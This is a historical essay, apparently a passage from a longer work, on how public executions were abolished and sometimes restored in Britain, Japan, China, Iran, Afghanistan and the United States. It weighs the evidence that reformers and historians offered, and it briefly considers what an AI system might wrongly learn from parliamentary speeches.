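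Serjeant Gaselee, who moved the rejection of the bill, did raise the treatment of prisoners. He quoted a witness who said that the hangman William Calcraft hanged people as if they were dogs, and he feared that Calcraft would be rougher still where nobody could see. He also claimed that a poor man had a right to die in public so that he could tell the people he was innocent. Gaselee was not much of a humanitarian, since he said in the same speech that he did not see why the House should consider the criminal. But his worry about Calcraft was reasonable, and it was a reason to keep executions public.

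Silence in a debate is weak evidence about what the speakers felt. Gilpin said he had once gone to watch a hanging but felt sick and turned away before the prisoner came out, yet he disavowed "any maudlin sentimentality". Dickens began his series, in *To the Editors of the Daily News, 23 February 1846*, by insisting he wrote "in no spirit of sympathy with the criminal". Both men apparently thought open pity would lose them support.

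### Two accounts of the same crowd

Much of the case for the bill depended on what the crowds were like, and historians still disagree about this. In a 1989 essay, Thomas Laqueur described English execution crowds as a kind of carnival. McGowen accepts that there were carnival moments and disreputable behaviour, but he calls Laqueur's picture a caricature that repeats what middle-class moralists said about the crowd and drops only their disapproval.

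Two witnesses described the crowd at the Mannings' hanging very differently. Dickens thought it inconceivably wicked. Bowyer, who had spent the night before the hanging in the same crowd, told the Commons that newspapers exaggerated the horrors and that scandalous conduct was the exception. He had heard a man he took for a criminal say he knew many who would think no more of killing than of eating breakfast "if it wasn't for this", and the men around him agreed.

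Bowyer and Dickens even disagreed about what people in the crowd meant when they called "Hats off!" as the prisoner appeared. Bowyer heard the call amid a noise that he took for horror and terror. At Courvoisier's execution, Dickens had hoped for a moment that it was a sign of respect, then decided that people only wanted a better view, as they would at a play. Richard Cobden, a prominent radical politician, once compared the laughter after a hanging to boys whistling in a churchyard, which would make it a sign of fear.

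Both witnesses were campaigning at the time, and Bowyer's anecdote proves less than he thought because, as another member pointed out, "this" could have meant the death penalty rather than its public display. Still, the disagreement supports McGowen's caution. Most of the vivid descriptions of depraved crowds come from people who wanted to get rid of the crowds.

### The chaplain's count

In a letter of 9 March 1846, which appears in his *Miscellaneous Papers*, Dickens wrote that an English clergyman had questioned 167 people under sentence of death, and that only three had never watched an execution. He did not name the clergyman, but the figure seemed decisive. Four days later, in *To the Editors of the Daily News, 13 March 1846*, he used it again to argue that watching a hanging did not stop people from committing crimes.

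The clergyman was a Rev. Mr Roberts, probably John Roberts, a prison chaplain in Bristol. A magazine article against the death penalty had quoted him in May 1834 as saying that 164 of the 167 condemned convicts he had talked with "confessed" to having watched earlier hangings. This quotation is the closest we have to a primary source, and it now seems impossible to check. The numbers changed as people repeated them. In 1840 the reformer William Ewart told Parliament that it was 164 out of 168, and other writers made it 161 out of 167. A doctor at Winchester gaol later gave a similar figure of his own, 38 out of 40.

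Even the original version calls for caution. Walliss, Hough and Redman, in *‘Receive This as a Voice from the Dead’*, examined about a hundred newspaper accounts of executions between 1840 and 1868, and found that chaplains encouraged and sometimes cajoled prisoners to show suitable repentance. A prisoner who sensed that the chaplain wanted to hear about bad influences might have mentioned some. When Roberts asked his question, courts still sentenced people to death for many kinds of theft, or had only just stopped. So most of his 167 had probably not killed anyone, but Dickens first used the count in a letter about murder.

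Even if every answer was true, the count shows only that 98 percent of condemned prisoners had watched an execution. To learn whether watching was linked to crime, we also need the share of watchers among similar people who were never condemned. The condemned included 164 watchers and 3 non-watchers, a ratio of about 55 to 1. Dividing this by the ratio of watchers to non-watchers in the comparison group gives the odds of being condemned for people who had watched, relative to people who had not. The table does this for several guesses about the comparison group, using both versions of the count.

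| Share of similar people, never condemned, who had watched a hanging | Relative odds for watchers if 164 of 167 had watched | Relative odds if 161 of 167 had watched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 55 | 27 |
| 90% | 6 | 3 |
| 98% | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 99% | 0.55 | 0.27 |

If half of the comparison group had seen a hanging, the association would be very strong. If 98 percent had, there would be almost none, and at 99 percent, people who had seen one would have been about half as likely to be condemned as people who had not. Changing 164 to 161 roughly halves every figure, because the calculation depends on the few prisoners who said they had not seen a hanging.

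Neither Roberts nor Dickens gave the share of people in general who had seen a hanging, but it was probably high. The 1834 article described van-loads of people arriving for a hanging at Maidstone from almost every road, with a great many boys between ten and sixteen. Its author took this as proof of corruption, but it is also a reason to expect that most people in the neighbourhood, honest or not, had seen a hanging.

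Even a comparison group would not have shown whether watching hangings led people to crime, because thieves already went to them to pick pockets. And a survey of condemned prisoners cannot include anyone whom the gallows had frightened out of crime. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a member of Parliament, made this point in the Commons in April 1868, according to Hansard. We partly know whom the death penalty has failed to deter, he said, "but who is there who knows whom it has deterred". The count does refute the claim that nobody who has seen a hanging will risk one, though perhaps nobody believed it.

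Dickens had another set of figures that did include a comparison. Executions for murder in England and Wales fell over five successive six-year periods, from 122 to 94, 75, 74 and finally 50. He quoted a committee that said the number of people sent for trial for murder had fallen gradually and constantly along with them. By the committee's own numbers, however, that decline was uneven. Cases sent for trial rose by seven between the second period and the third, while executions fell by a fifth. Cases then fell by only two in the fourth period. Nearly all of their decline came between the first and second periods and between the fourth and fifth.

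William Gregory, who supported the death penalty, had figures that supported the opposite conclusion. The Swiss canton of Fribourg had 26 murders in its last 18 years with the penalty and 47 in the first 16 years without it. Comparisons like these can't separate the effect of the law from other changes over the same years. They also concern how many people a state executes, while the bill was about whether to execute them in public. On that question, the House had little more than the impressions of officials.

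Evidence did help with a narrower problem. Opponents of the bill said the public would not believe in executions it could not see. Bowyer recalled a rumour that a wealthy murderer named Tawell was still alive and that a stuffed figure had been hanged in his place. Hibbert answered that private executions had caused no such suspicion in America, Prussia or Australia, and he pointed to the inquest that the bill required as a safeguard. The objection was specific enough to test against experience elsewhere.

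### Opponents of hanging who wanted it kept in public

The proposal to hide executions from the public divided the people who wanted to abolish the death penalty. Five of the twelve commissioners would not endorse it, and four of those five wanted immediate abolition. Cobden had made the case against it in a letter that Gilpin read to the House. He argued that supporters of hanging had always defended it as a public lesson, so they would be giving up their main argument if they asked for "secret hanging". He was sure that if they admitted hanging was too unclean for daylight, the English people "will have none of it".

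Gilpin partly agreed. He thought that moving executions indoors would remove three-quarters of the case for the death penalty, so perhaps he ought to welcome the bill. But he preferred that the country first decide whether to keep the death penalty at all. Other abolitionists supported the bill. George Denman voted for it partly because he saw it as a step towards abolition, and he expected public opinion to turn soon against "a secret act of assassination within the gaol". American abolitionists, as Linders found, had feared the opposite, that hiding the ugliness of executions would make the penalty easier to keep. Britain went on hanging people in private for 96 years, which suggests that the Americans understood the politics better.

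In April Gilpin proposed that the Commons abolish the death penalty instead of moving executions out of public view. He stressed the danger of a mistake that nobody could correct. In 1865 an Italian named Pollizzioni had been days from being hanged when a private citizen, not the police or the courts, found the evidence that he was innocent.

Mill spoke against him, and unusually he began with the prisoner's suffering. He defended hanging for the worst murders "on the very ground on which it is commonly attacked", humanity to the criminal. He called the alternative, hard labour for life, a living tomb, and concluded that "the short pang of a rapid death" was kinder. He also considered death the better deterrent, since people fear it out of proportion to what it involves. He thought a punishment ought to seem worse than it is, so that it deters people while causing less suffering.

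By that rule, Friedrich II's secret order to strangle prisoners before breaking them on the wheel was nearly ideal. Mill's argument is more serious than anything Hardy said about the criminal, and it comes close to Beccaria's principle of the least severity that will deter. But it assumes a rapid death, and English hangings were not reliably rapid. Neate's proposal for a less painful method, which came up again at the same sitting, would have been an easy way to make Mill's premise true. Mill also admitted that prisoners were thankful when the government commuted their sentences to imprisonment. He put this down to fear of the unknown, but the prisoners may have known what they preferred. If nobody can tell whom the gallows has deterred, that uncertainty also applies to Mill's own claim that it deters.

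Mill conceded more on wrongful convictions. He accepted that the objection had weight and said he would abolish the death penalty himself if English courts were as dangerous to the innocent as some on the Continent. The House rejected Gilpin's proposal by 127 to 23. The Common Reader's *A hanging and flogging sort of liberal* reports that John Bright, one of the commissioners who had wanted abolition, called the speech "deplorable" in his diary.

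### Reasons as data

Parliament was probably right to end public hanging, by the standard that nobody should suffer or be degraded more than a legitimate purpose requires. Killing someone in front of a jeering crowd is degrading, and nobody had shown that the crowd made the punishment a better deterrent. The reform could be right for this reason even though members hardly ever mentioned it. They mostly talked about the harm to spectators and the embarrassment to the country.

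This is a problem for anyone who wants to use their words as data. Hardy voted for the 1868 bill because he thought it would make hanging work better, and Denman voted for it partly because he hoped it would end hanging. An AI system trained only on the votes would have no basis for choosing which man to follow on the next question.

The speeches contain more information, but much of it would mislead the system. It could easily learn from them that public executions are wrong because of how poor people behave in the street. It would then rightly object to a public hanging at Newgate in 1868, but would wrongly have no objection to a man strangling slowly behind a prison wall. It might also condemn a harmless fair where poor people drank and sang.

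Adding more speeches of the same kind would not fix this, because the speakers left out the same reason from similar motives. They chose reasons they expected to persuade the House, and they did not include pity for murderers. The missing reason appears in the record in Neate's failed proposal and in Dickens's admission that he would have saved Courvoisier. But such passages are rare, and a system that gave more weight to more frequent reasons would learn to treat them as noise.

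## Foreign judgement and legal reform in Japan and China

Hardy, Gilpin and Mill only had to persuade fellow members of Parliament, but reformers in Japan and China also had to think about foreign governments, which cited the cruelty of local punishments as a reason to keep their own citizens out of local courts.

Those governments relied on extraterritoriality, the treaty right of foreigners to a trial before their own consul. Britain obtained this right from China after the Opium War of 1839–42, and the United States and France did the same in 1844. Japan conceded it in 1858. A British merchant who killed a man in Shanghai would be tried by a British official under British law. *Jurisdictional Politics in Canton and the First English Translation* (2023) calls this arrangement a powerful symbol of China's semi-colonial status.

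Song-Chuan Chen, in Ward's edited volume, traces the belief that Chinese law was despotic to two cases in which Chinese officials strangled Western sailors for murder. Chen compares them with the punishments of other foreigners convicted of murder in China, and concludes that the two cases did not reflect how Chinese courts usually treated foreigners. British newspapers sensationalised the cases in the 1830s, although George Thomas Staunton, a British expert on Chinese law, disagreed with their account.

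Extraterritoriality, which exempted foreigners from local courts, gave both governments a reason to soften their punishments, whether or not they thought the punishments were wrong. If foreigners were exempt because the law was cruel, a milder law might end the exemption. According to Xu's *Negotiating Western Models and Chinese Practices*, Britain, the United States and Japan promised in commercial treaties of 1902 and 1903 to give up extraterritoriality once China's laws, their administration and "other considerations" justified it. The foreign powers would decide when these conditions were met, and they benefited from deciding that they had not been.

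China also lost control over some of its own subjects because of its punishments. In 1865 Hong Kong's government handed over Hou Yutian, an officer of the defeated Taiping rebels, and officials in Canton had him sliced to death. Day (2025) explains in *The Origin of the “Political Offense Exception” in Sino-British Extradition* that the British public reacted so strongly that Britain changed its procedure for returning fugitives. Britain later refused to return many people whose offences it considered political. Yet English law still provided for the quartering of traitors in 1865. In the *Introduction* to the same book, Day points out that China and Europe had treated political criminals with similar severity before the late eighteenth century. The Qianlong Emperor sentenced a dissident to slicing in 1736, and executioners in Paris tore Damiens apart in 1757.

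### Japan

A text accompanying a photograph from about 1868 on the site Luminous-Lint ranks the Japanese death penalties of the time from mildest to harshest: beheading, beheading followed by display of the head, crucifixion for crimes such as killing a parent, and burning alive for arson. The killing itself was often less public than this list suggests. In Edo, now Tokyo, executioners carried out ordinary beheadings inside the jailhouse, and officials then displayed the heads of worse offenders at the edge of the city.

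*Punishment and power in the making of modern Japan* (Botsman, 2005) is the main English-language history of these punishments. Botsman accepts that the punishments of the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century to 1868, were ferocious, but argues that they belonged to a sophisticated system of order that had its own limits. The shoguns' officials also experimented with other punishments, including a stockade in Edo where inmates had to work. Some historians see the beginnings of the modern prison in such experiments, but Botsman thinks Western powers forced a break between the two by using the image of Oriental barbarism to justify their expansion.

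The Meiji government, which replaced the shogun in 1868, soon abolished burning and crucifixion. It ended the public display of severed heads in 1879. A new penal code, which a French jurist had helped to draft, came into force in 1882. It made hanging the only method of execution for ordinary crimes and required that it take place inside a prison, before officials. Britain agreed in 1894 to give up its consular courts in Japan, and they closed in 1899.

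The order of events suggests that Japan was satisfying its foreign critics, but Botsman does not think they simply imposed the reforms. Meiji officials discovered that a modern prison could impress foreigners and help control people at home. Foucault's account of punishment fits this fairly well, except that the officials had a foreign audience as well as a domestic one.

Botsman ends with the Japanese empire, where ideas about progress and civilisation shaped the punishment of colonial subjects. Japan took Taiwan from China in 1895, and in 1904 its officials there introduced flogging for Chinese residents, decades after Japan had given it up at home. They could defend this by saying that a less civilised people needed harsher treatment, which was close to what Europeans had recently said about Japan. These officials may have learned from European criticism how to rank peoples, but they had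 not concluded that flogging degrades the person flogged, since that would have been equally true in Taiwan.

Executions within Japan became less painful and more secret. Lin found in *Death Penalty in Modern Japan (1868–1945)* that these changes together separated the public from what happened in the execution chamber. Abolitionists gradually turned from the suffering of prisoners to social questions and abstract theory. Most people regarded the reforms as progress, but the state's reliance on executions did not fall much. Lin thinks the public's detachment helped the death penalty survive. That is plausible, though one country's history cannot show how long the penalty would have lasted if people had continued to see executions.

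### What China abolished in 1905

The Chinese punishment that most shocked foreigners was *lingchi*, or slicing. Thomas Meadows, a British consular officer, watched it in Canton in 1851 from about twenty-five yards away. After beheading thirty-three men, the executioner cut the forehead, chest and thighs of their ringleader, who was tied to a cross, and beheaded him after four or five minutes. Europeans called this death by a thousand cuts, but Bourgon and Erismann (2014), in *Figures of Deterrence in Late Imperial China*, put the usual number of cuts at no more than eight to ten.

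Researchers found records of about 1,140 people whom the Qing dynasty executed by slicing between 1644 and 1905. That is four to five a year in an enormous empire, although the archives have gaps and the true number must be higher. An earlier historian estimated that the ordinary review of death sentences covered 2,000 to 3,000 cases a year and confirmed 12 to 40 percent of them, so hundreds of people a year died by other methods. Officials had first used slicing against rebels and bandits, but under the Qing they increasingly used it against disobedient children and wives who killed their husbands.

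Slicing was also never one of the "Five Punishments", the list that had opened Chinese codes since the Tang dynasty (618–907). The only forms of death on that list were strangling and beheading. People sentenced to slicing were excluded from the annual review that spared most people under sentence of death. The Mongols added slicing to the code after they conquered China, as Bourgon and Erismann explain. A Chinese jurist could therefore condemn it as a foreign conqueror's addition to Chinese law.

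The opportunity came after the Boxer Uprising of 1900, a revolt against foreigners that ended with foreign armies in Beijing. In 1901 two governors-general, Zhang Zhidong and Liu Kunyi, sent the throne a formal petition on legal reform. They complained that foreigners visited Chinese prisons, watched interrogators torture people, and sneered at this contempt for human beings, according to Zhao's *The Obsession of China in Learning Western Institutions to Prohibit Tortures*. The next year the court appointed two commissioners, Shen Jiaben and Wu Tingfang, to revise the law. Shen had spent some thirty years at the Board of Punishments, which reviewed all capital cases. *Shen Jiaben (1840-1913)* (Ng and Palmer, 2023) reports that Western forces had arrested him in 1901 because they wrongly thought he supported the Boxers. Wu had trained as a barrister in London and practised in Hong Kong.

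On 24 April 1905, Shen and Wu asked the throne to abolish slicing, the exposure of severed heads, and the mutilation of offenders who had died before their execution. They wrote that Westerners living in China called its laws inhumane and used this as an excuse not to obey them. They pointed out that the Tang code had not included slicing. They also argued that these punishments were useless, because a dead man cannot learn from being cut and people who often see such things become crueller. William Smith had made a similar plea for his own corpse in 1750, and Beccaria had made the point about spectators in 1764.

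The throne agreed at once, and beheading became the harshest legal penalty. Bans on flogging and most judicial torture followed. Bourgon (2003), in *Abolishing ‘Cruel Punishments’*, considers this the start of a new era, even though officials often broke the new rules. The state had practised these cruelties openly and by law before 1905, but afterwards it could only tolerate them with some shame, and it eventually prosecuted some of the people responsible.

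Beheadings still took place in front of crowds after the 1905 reform. In 1907, with the help of a Japanese expert, Shen's commission completed a draft criminal code that allowed execution only by strangling in private. Senior officials attacked the draft, mainly because it no longer punished offences against parents and husbands more harshly. The dynasty fell before the code took effect, and the new Republic adopted it in 1912.

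| Change in law | Japan | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggravated punishments end | By 1879 | 1905 |
| Executions move out of public view | 1882 | 1912 |
| Britain gives up its consular courts | 1899 | 1943 |

China's law changed faster than its practice. During the Taiping rebellion of 1850–64, the throne let provincial authorities execute rebels and bandits without sending the case to Beijing, and the authorities kept doing so long after the rebellion ended. Guo finds in *The speed of justice* that such summary executions were already becoming more common in the eighteenth century. Xu describes how the governor of Henan asked in 1908 for permission to skip even the provincial authorities' approval. When two other governors-general wanted to keep the practice, the Ministry of Law asked whether robbers had not multiplied despite it. The ministry's position prevailed officially, but soldiers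 and police were still shooting people in public decades later.

Foreign powers were slow to give up their courts after legal reform. Britain and the United States gave up theirs in China 38 years after the memorial, when they were fighting Japan and needed China as an ally. Japan recovered jurisdiction sooner, but it had also become a military power. Milder laws may have been necessary to recover jurisdiction, but they were not enough on their own.

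### Foreign pressure or Chinese law

Historians disagree about why China abolished its cruel punishments. Ng and Palmer describe the legal reforms as a response to Western incursions, especially extraterritoriality. They think Shen had concluded that a more Western legal system was the best way to end extraterritoriality. Bourgon argues instead that the abolition had Chinese roots.

The odd legal status of slicing and the long history of Chinese argument about cruelty both support Bourgon. Courts in ancient China tattooed offenders' faces, cut off noses and feet, and castrated men. Ho (2019), in *Debates on Mutilating Corporal Punishments and Theories of Punishment*, calls the dispute over these penalties one of the most enduring in Chinese legal thought. Chinese officials could recognise that a punishment was too cruel without European criticism. Xu stresses Western influence on the reforms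 as a whole but accepts that Bourgon is right about the three punishments of 1905, because Chinese reformers had long been trying to abolish them.

But these efforts had failed until foreign armies occupied Beijing and foreign governments offered to give up their jurisdiction in China in return for legal reform. The best explanation combines both causes. Chinese legal arguments explain why these punishments were among the first to be abolished, and why Shen and Wu could attack them without appearing to attack Chinese law. The court had ignored such arguments before, and foreign pressure explains why it accepted them in 1905.

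The commissioners chose arguments that would work on a conservative court, so their own words can't settle the matter. In May 1905, the official Liu Pengnian objected to the proposal to restrict torture in interrogations. He said foreign countries could manage without torture because they had detectives, lawyers and rules of procedure, which China lacked. Shen and Wu replied that torture separated Chinese law from foreign law more than anything else did, so ending extraterritoriality required the change. They then said they were only enforcing an existing Chinese rule that a confession must be willing, not copying foreigners. Xu thinks this was quite a stretch, since Qing law plainly allowed torture.

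They also argued that torture convicts the innocent and frees the guilty, because timid people confess and tough ones hold out. This argument depended on neither foreign opinion nor Chinese precedent, and it is the best evidence in their writings to the court on torture that they understood what was wrong with the practice. It is not proof, since officials can use a good argument for other purposes.

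Some Chinese writers at the time already distinguished between the two motives. In August 1904, an editorial in the *Warning Bell*, a Chinese newspaper, recalled that the diplomat Xue Fucheng had proposed Western laws for the treaty ports, where foreigners lived, and the old laws for the rest of the country. Its author thought Xue had wanted to please Westerners and had not recognised that Chinese law was cruel. The author feared that the current government was no better, and wrote that reform had to come from love of the people.

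### The beating of Shen Jin

In July 1903 the Qing court had a chance to show foreigners how much it had changed. Police in Shanghai's foreign-run settlement had arrested several writers from the radical newspaper *Subao* for sedition, and foreign diplomats were deciding whether to grant the court's request to hand them over. Meanwhile, the Empress Dowager Cixi, who controlled the government, had Shen Jin, a journalist and revolutionary unrelated to Shen Jiaben, beaten to death with bamboo in a Beijing prison, a method of execution not included in the Five Punishments.

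The news provoked outrage in China and abroad. On 4 August, a member of the British Parliament cited the killing and asked whether Britain would refuse to surrender the *Subao* prisoners, and the minister, Lord Cranborne, said the question was still under consideration (Hansard, 1903). The foreign powers never surrendered them, and a court in the settlement sentenced the two best-known writers to two and three years in prison.

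*Debating Chinese Cruelty*, a study of the case, argues that the government's aim of convincing Western powers that its law was civilised conflicted with its aim of punishing revolutionaries quickly. China had promised reform less than a year earlier and foreigners were watching closely, yet the court chose the more brutal course. This is a problem for the simplest version of the foreign-pressure theory, because foreign pressure evidently had little influence when Cixi felt threatened.

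The case counts even more strongly against the idea that the court had come to see cruelty as wrong, because the court was willing to beat a man to death in private after it had started the reforms that would end slicing. Shen Jiaben needed Cixi's approval, and her motives differed from his. The scandal may have made her more willing to give that approval 21 months later, though the timing alone does not prove this.

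### Punishment in the British Empire

Britain expected China to meet standards it did not apply in its own empire. In April 1857 the *Illustrated London News* wrote that the Chinese penal code was "marked by great barbarity", in a passage Zhao quotes. Within a few months, British officers in India were tying rebels to the mouths of cannon and firing the guns in front of assembled troops.

Colonial authorities kept mutilation for longer than Britain did, and they also carried out mass executions under martial law. These executions had no parallel in nineteenth-century Britain, according to Anderson in *Execution and its Aftermath in the Nineteenth-Century*. Colonial officials believed that subject peoples thought about death differently from Europeans, and chose methods accordingly. According to Ward's summary of Anderson's evidence, in many cases they deliberately violated local beliefs about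 the body and the afterlife to make an execution more frightening. British officials therefore sometimes used their knowledge of what people found especially degrading to punish them.

Around the middle of the century, the Colonial Office began an enquiry to bring colonial executions into line with British ones, but it left out India, which another department governed. Anderson notes that some colonies had moved executions out of public view before Britain did. Others did so much later. According to the Round Table's *Book review* of Stacey Hynd's *Imperial Gallows*, a history of the death penalty in British Africa, officials justified public executions when they were nervous in some early years of colonial rule, and again when they felt unusually threatened. Campbell (2026) writes in *Reluctant Abolitionists* that Britain ended hanging for murder at home in 1965, but many of its last colonies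 kept capital murder laws until the 1990s.

Westerners were also inconsistent when they dealt with China directly. In their demands after the Boxer uprising, they appealed variously to international law, honour, Christianity and civilisation, and sometimes called for violence against the Chinese without any real principle (Schroer, 2018, *Multinormativity in Western Arguments Regarding Punishment of the Boxers and their Patrons*).

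Slicing was cruel, and abolishing it was a correction by the standard that nobody should suffer more than a legitimate purpose requires, even if the foreigners who demanded it were hypocrites. But their hypocrisy is a reason to trust their judgement less. People who were horrified by a slicing in Canton and approved of execution by cannon in India were reacting partly to who was doing the killing. Chinese officials had reason to examine a practice that foreigners condemned, but they could not tell from the condemnation alone whether it was wrong.

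### Learning and complying

A government may change its law because it has learned from a critic or because it is complying with a stronger power. If it has learned, it has accepted a reason that it must apply wherever the same facts hold, whereas complying only requires it to change what the stronger power notices and cares about. Both may lead to the same law, so the law itself is poor evidence of which happened.

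A better test of whether a reform was more than compliance is how the state behaved where foreign critics had no influence. Xue Fucheng's plan to keep the old laws outside the treaty ports would have been pure compliance. Japanese flogging in Taiwan looks similar, as do the summary executions in the Chinese provinces. Yuan Shuxun, a governor who supported the new criminal code because China had to compete with the great powers, later asked to keep summary execution for bandits. The abolition of slicing looks less like compliance, because it applied across the empire and protected Chinese offenders, whom most foreign merchants cared very little about.

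Chinese thinkers who learned from Europe also disagreed with it. Yan Fu, who translated Montesquieu into Chinese, rejected his general case for mild punishment because he thought the law also had to terrify criminals. But he agreed with Montesquieu about torture, and blamed its use in China on the legal system and badly educated interrogators. Someone who only wanted to please Europeans would have had no reason to reject either argument. Shen Jiaben was similarly independent. Zhao quotes him as saying that European, American and Japanese death penalties had also been extremely cruel until recently. He also judged China against its own past, a standard that foreigners had not set. He complained that it had more than 840 capital offences, at least 70 percent more than at the start of the dynasty, and that this burden appalled Chinese people as well as outsiders.

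Another test is whether a reform lasts once the pressure ends. Governments can reverse such reforms, as Iran did when it returned to public execution. China did not restore slicing after 1943, when it no longer had consular courts to get rid of, but by then few officials could have remembered using it. A reform that one generation accepts under pressure can seem obvious to the next, which may never have heard the arguments for it.

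## Why some reforms of punishment lasted and others were reversed

No British government tried to bring back public hanging after an 1868 Act abolished it. Any later Parliament could have repealed the Act, but, as McGowen noted, the old arguments for executing people in public had disappeared. Iran also gave up public execution, though more gradually, and returned to it after 1979. In the American South, mobs continued to lynch people in public while the states were moving executions indoors.

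### Iran and Afghanistan

Under the Qajar shahs, who ruled Iran until 1925, executioners killed people in public squares, sometimes by blowing them from cannon. The Constitutional Revolution of 1905–11 gave the country a parliament, and its supporters wanted written laws and regular courts to replace the will of the ruler. They continued public executions at first, and in July 1909 they hanged Fazlollah Nuri, a senior cleric who had opposed the constitution, in front of a crowd in Tehran.

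Public executions declined in Iran and were rare under the two Pahlavi shahs, who ruled from 1925 to 1979. The first, Reza Shah, adopted a criminal code based largely on French law and built a large modern prison in Tehran. His son's secret police tortured political prisoners, but not in public.

After Iran's 1979 revolution, firing squads shot several of the shah's generals on the roof of a school, and newspapers printed photographs of the bodies. In the early 1980s the Islamic Republic restored flogging, amputation and retaliation in kind. Officials also hanged people in the street, often from construction cranes.

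The Pahlavi shahs took Iran's courts away from the clergy, but the seminaries kept teaching Islamic criminal law during the decades when judges mostly ignored it. When the monarchy fell, the clergy were organised, had a complete alternative ready, and associated the existing law with a ruler they hated. England had no comparable institution that preserved the case for public hanging at Tyburn.

Most Muslim countries that use the death penalty carry it out in private, so Islamic law does not fully explain why some executions are still public. Iran's clerics have treated publicity as a matter of policy. In 2008 the head of the judiciary, an ayatollah, ordered that no public execution take place without his approval and banned the publication of photographs. Amnesty International's *Death penalty in 2025* (2026) counts at least 2,159 executions in Iran that year, the most since 1981, of which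 only 11 were public.

Afghanistan's reform had much less time to take hold. The Taliban executed people in Kabul's football stadium when they first ruled, from 1996 to 2001. The republic that replaced them kept the death penalty but generally carried out executions in prison. The Taliban took power again in August 2021 and have since brought back public executions and floggings (UN Geneva, 2024).

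By April 2025, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) had counted at least ten of these executions, four of them announced on a single day. *Human rights situation in Afghanistan* (2026), a report by the UN mission there (UNAMA), describes two more in 2025. In both, a relative of the murder victims shot the prisoner in a sports stadium. In the execution at Khost on 2 December, the relative was reportedly a boy under 18.

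The Taliban want people to watch executions but not to photograph or film them. A photograph from Khost that accompanies *US plans for livestreamed execution* (Melley, 2026) shows a poster banning cameras, phones and weapons from the stadium. Early modern rulers did not need such a rule, because spectators could spread news of an execution only by talking or writing about it.

### Lynching in the United States

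Lynching is not, by definition, public execution, because no court orders it. But the mobs who lynched Black people in the South copied much of what courts once did. In 1893 a mob in Paris, Texas, accused Henry Smith of killing a small girl. They put him on a high platform in front of about ten thousand people, tortured him with hot irons and burned him alive. The platform served the same purpose as the mound at Hamburg in 1616.

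Weak or slow law does not explain the lynching of Jesse Washington in Waco, Texas, in May 1916. A jury had just convicted Washington, a Black teenager, of murder and sentenced him to death. Spectators dragged him out of the courtroom, mutilated him and burned him outside the city hall while more than ten thousand people watched. A photographer sold postcards of the body.

The state would soon have killed Washington anyway, so the mob must have wanted something that a legal hanging did not provide. Garland thinks such mobs deliberately revived the old tortures because they considered the modern punishment too mild and too dignified for a Black man accused of killing or raping a white person. On this view, reforming official punishment made mob punishment more attractive, because cruelty that the law had given up could now mark its victims as unworthy of legal punishment.

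Moving executions out of public view cannot have been the main cause of lynching. Northern states moved executions into jail yards from the 1830s, and lynching on the Southern scale did not follow there. Southern mobs also lynched people in places where the sheriff still hanged prisoners in public. They could do it because white officials tolerated or helped them and juries would not convict the killers.

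The evidence of a connection is more direct in Kentucky. In 1910, the state had adopted the electric chair, which it used inside a prison. In 1920, soon after soldiers in Lexington fired on a crowd trying to lynch a Black prisoner, legislators brought back local hanging for rape, offering the public a legal version of lynching.

In 1936 a prosecutor in Owensboro used this law against Rainey Bethea, a Black man who had reportedly confessed to raping and murdering a white woman. He charged Bethea only with rape, because a murder conviction would have led to the electric chair. Thousands of people came to the hanging. *The U.S. last held a public execution in the 1930s* (Treisman, 2026) describes public outrage over the spectacle, and Kentucky repealed the law two years later. A reform that seemed settled in 1910 had been reversed for one crime within ten years, without any change of regime.

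Visibility also helped the opponents of lynching. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People printed the Waco photographs in its magazine two months after the killing, so pictures that white people had bought as souvenirs became evidence against them. Killings before large crowds became rare by the 1940s, and murderers with the same motives acted in secret. The two men who murdered 14-year-old Emmett Till in Mississippi in 1955 sank his body in a river. His mother held an open-coffin funeral in Chicago so that people would see what the killers had done.

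### The livestream of 2026

Amnesty recorded at least 17 public executions in 2025, 11 in Iran and six in Afghanistan, out of at least 2,707 executions worldwide. The true number of public executions is probably higher, since Amnesty had no usable figures for North Korea, where refugees have long described them. Even so, governments that still execute many people now very rarely do it in public.

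The American plan to livestream Nidal Hasan's execution would have added a third country to the list. *Fort Hood shooter is executed by Army firing squad* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026) reports that Hegseth wanted people to see that there were "serious consequences for these types of things". According to *Public executions in the US were once a community spectacle* (Golden, 2026), it would have been the country's first public execution since hangings in Kentucky in 1936 and Missouri in 1937.

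The law offered little protection against the plan to livestream Nidal Hasan's execution. Associated Press reports carried by PBS News in October noted that the Army's execution rules do not mention broadcasting, and that hardly anyone except Hasan seemed able to challenge the plan in court. Public opinion was a bigger obstacle. ABC News' *Wide majority of Americans oppose livestreaming Nidal Hasan’s execution* (2026) reports a poll in which eight in ten Americans opposed the stream, as did 64 percent of Republicans. The poll came out on the morning of the day Trump dropped the plan, though his advisers were already having doubts.

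In the same poll, 53 percent supported shooting Hasan, but 69 percent of those supporters did not want it livestreamed. This looks like what Gatrell calls squeamishness, the wish not to see suffering that one is willing to allow. But they could have had other reasons, since many critics in both parties warned that the images could help extremists recruit, and experts told parents that clips would reach their children. Someone with either concern might not object to an execution in front of a few adults.

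Although Trump cancelled the stream, soldiers still had orders to film the execution from several angles so that the Defense Department could publish it later, according to a CBS News report cited in Scripps News' *Military filmed Nidal Hasan's execution for potential social media release* (2026). If the report is correct, only a government decision now keeps the footage from the public.

### What made a reform last

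A better means of control, such as the prison, probably matters when a state first abolishes public execution, but it does not prevent a return, as Foucault's account suggests it should. Iran had modern prisons, a national police force and a feared secret police in 1979, and Texas had a state prison and a working death penalty in 1916. In both places, prisons had made public executions unnecessary for keeping order, but people who wanted them for other reasons brought them back.

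Entrenching a reform in law has a better record, within limits. Kyrgyzstan stopped executing people in 1998. It banned the death penalty in 2010, when it ratified a UN treaty, the Second Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, according to the Council of Europe. In 2025 the government proposed to restore the penalty. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a website on constitutional law, this would need a referendum or a large majority in parliament, and a state cannot legally withdraw from the treaty. In December the Constitutional Court ruled the proposed amendments impermissible, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Kyrgyz Republic* (2025). But in 2026 the human rights defender Aziza Abdirasulova warned that the question remained open.

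That case concerned the death penalty itself rather than whether executions were public, but it shows that entrenchment delays a government that still obeys its own courts. Entrenchment was not needed in England, and it gave no protection in Iran, where the revolutionaries replaced the constitution, or in Afghanistan, where the Taliban set it aside.

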